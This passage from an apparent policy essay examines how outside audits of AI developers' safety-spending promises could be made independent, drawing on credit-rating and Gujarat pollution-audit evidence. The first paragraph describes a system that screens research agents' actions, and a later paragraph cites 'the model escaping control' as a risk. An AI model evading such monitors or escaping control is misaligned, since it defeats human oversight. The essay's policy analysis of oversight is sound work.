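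An audit of controls suits the parts of safety work that run every day. Anthropic screens the actions of its research agents before the agents carry them out. In August 2026 the system made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, and about 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers. An auditor could plant forbidden actions and count how many the system stopped, or check how long the urgent cases waited. Longer waits would be a sign that the company had cut the reviewing staff. But a company could close all its long-term research projects and still pass this audit, because no daily procedure would fail as a result.

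A spending promise therefore needs input checks first, with a review of what the sampled projects are for. The other two checks can then show whether the spending did any good.

### Who would do the checking

Anthropic has promised to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They are to monitor the compute figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. Such access would let them sample projects and question the people running them. But Anthropic decides whom to admit, and no law stops it from asking evaluators to leave, so those who want to stay have a reason to soften their criticism. OpenAI's matching promise has the same weakness.

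The evaluator METR has had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Donations give it some independence from the companies, but its budget depends on what donors give rather than on how much there is to check.

State laws can make outside audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires them, so a developer there could not drop them when they became inconvenient. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would instead require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, where people could report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment can help expose a bad auditor, but it does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one on the list.

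The proposed federal laws differ in whom auditors and evaluators answer to. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire its own auditor every year. Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shown to members of Congress, would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and review each developer regularly. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That duty would help an evaluator who feared offending a client, because staying silent would be illegal. Registration alone would not determine which evaluator a developer gets or who pays for the work.

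Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that developers would also have to publish their test findings. But an evaluator who discovered that a company had halved its safety research would have no near-term risk to report. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including the Illinois audit duty.

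### When the audited company pays the auditor

Credit ratings show that a judgment can depend on who pays for it. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings of American corporate bonds. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

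The strongest evidence that different rules can change this comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories needed a pollution audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%.

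For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers changed the rules in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most. The experiment changed several rules together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But the same kind of auditor, often from the same firms, reported far more honestly when the factory no longer controlled the work and the pay.

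A government could copy most of this for AI. It could charge developers a fee, put the money in a common fund, assign evaluators from a register, and have a second team repeat part of each review without seeing the first team's conclusions. The second team would matter more than it did in Gujarat, because an engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a project was safety research. Regulators would first need to learn how often such disagreements happen, or they might mistake reasonable judgments for false ones and punish them.

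Dismissing an AI evaluator should be covered by a separate rule. A listed American company that replaces its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the auditor must say publicly whether the company's account is correct. Extending this rule to AI evaluators would make the spending commitment harder to override, since a developer could no longer remove a critic quietly.

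A shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Even an audit costing $20 million a year would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on compute. People who can judge whether an experiment advances safety or capability have often worked for a leading developer, or may hope to. If only a handful of organisations can do the audits, assigning them at random offers little protection, because each organisation will soon be auditing the same developer again. Banning auditors from taking a job with an audited company for two years would give them less reason to please it, but would also discourage some of the few people able to do the work.
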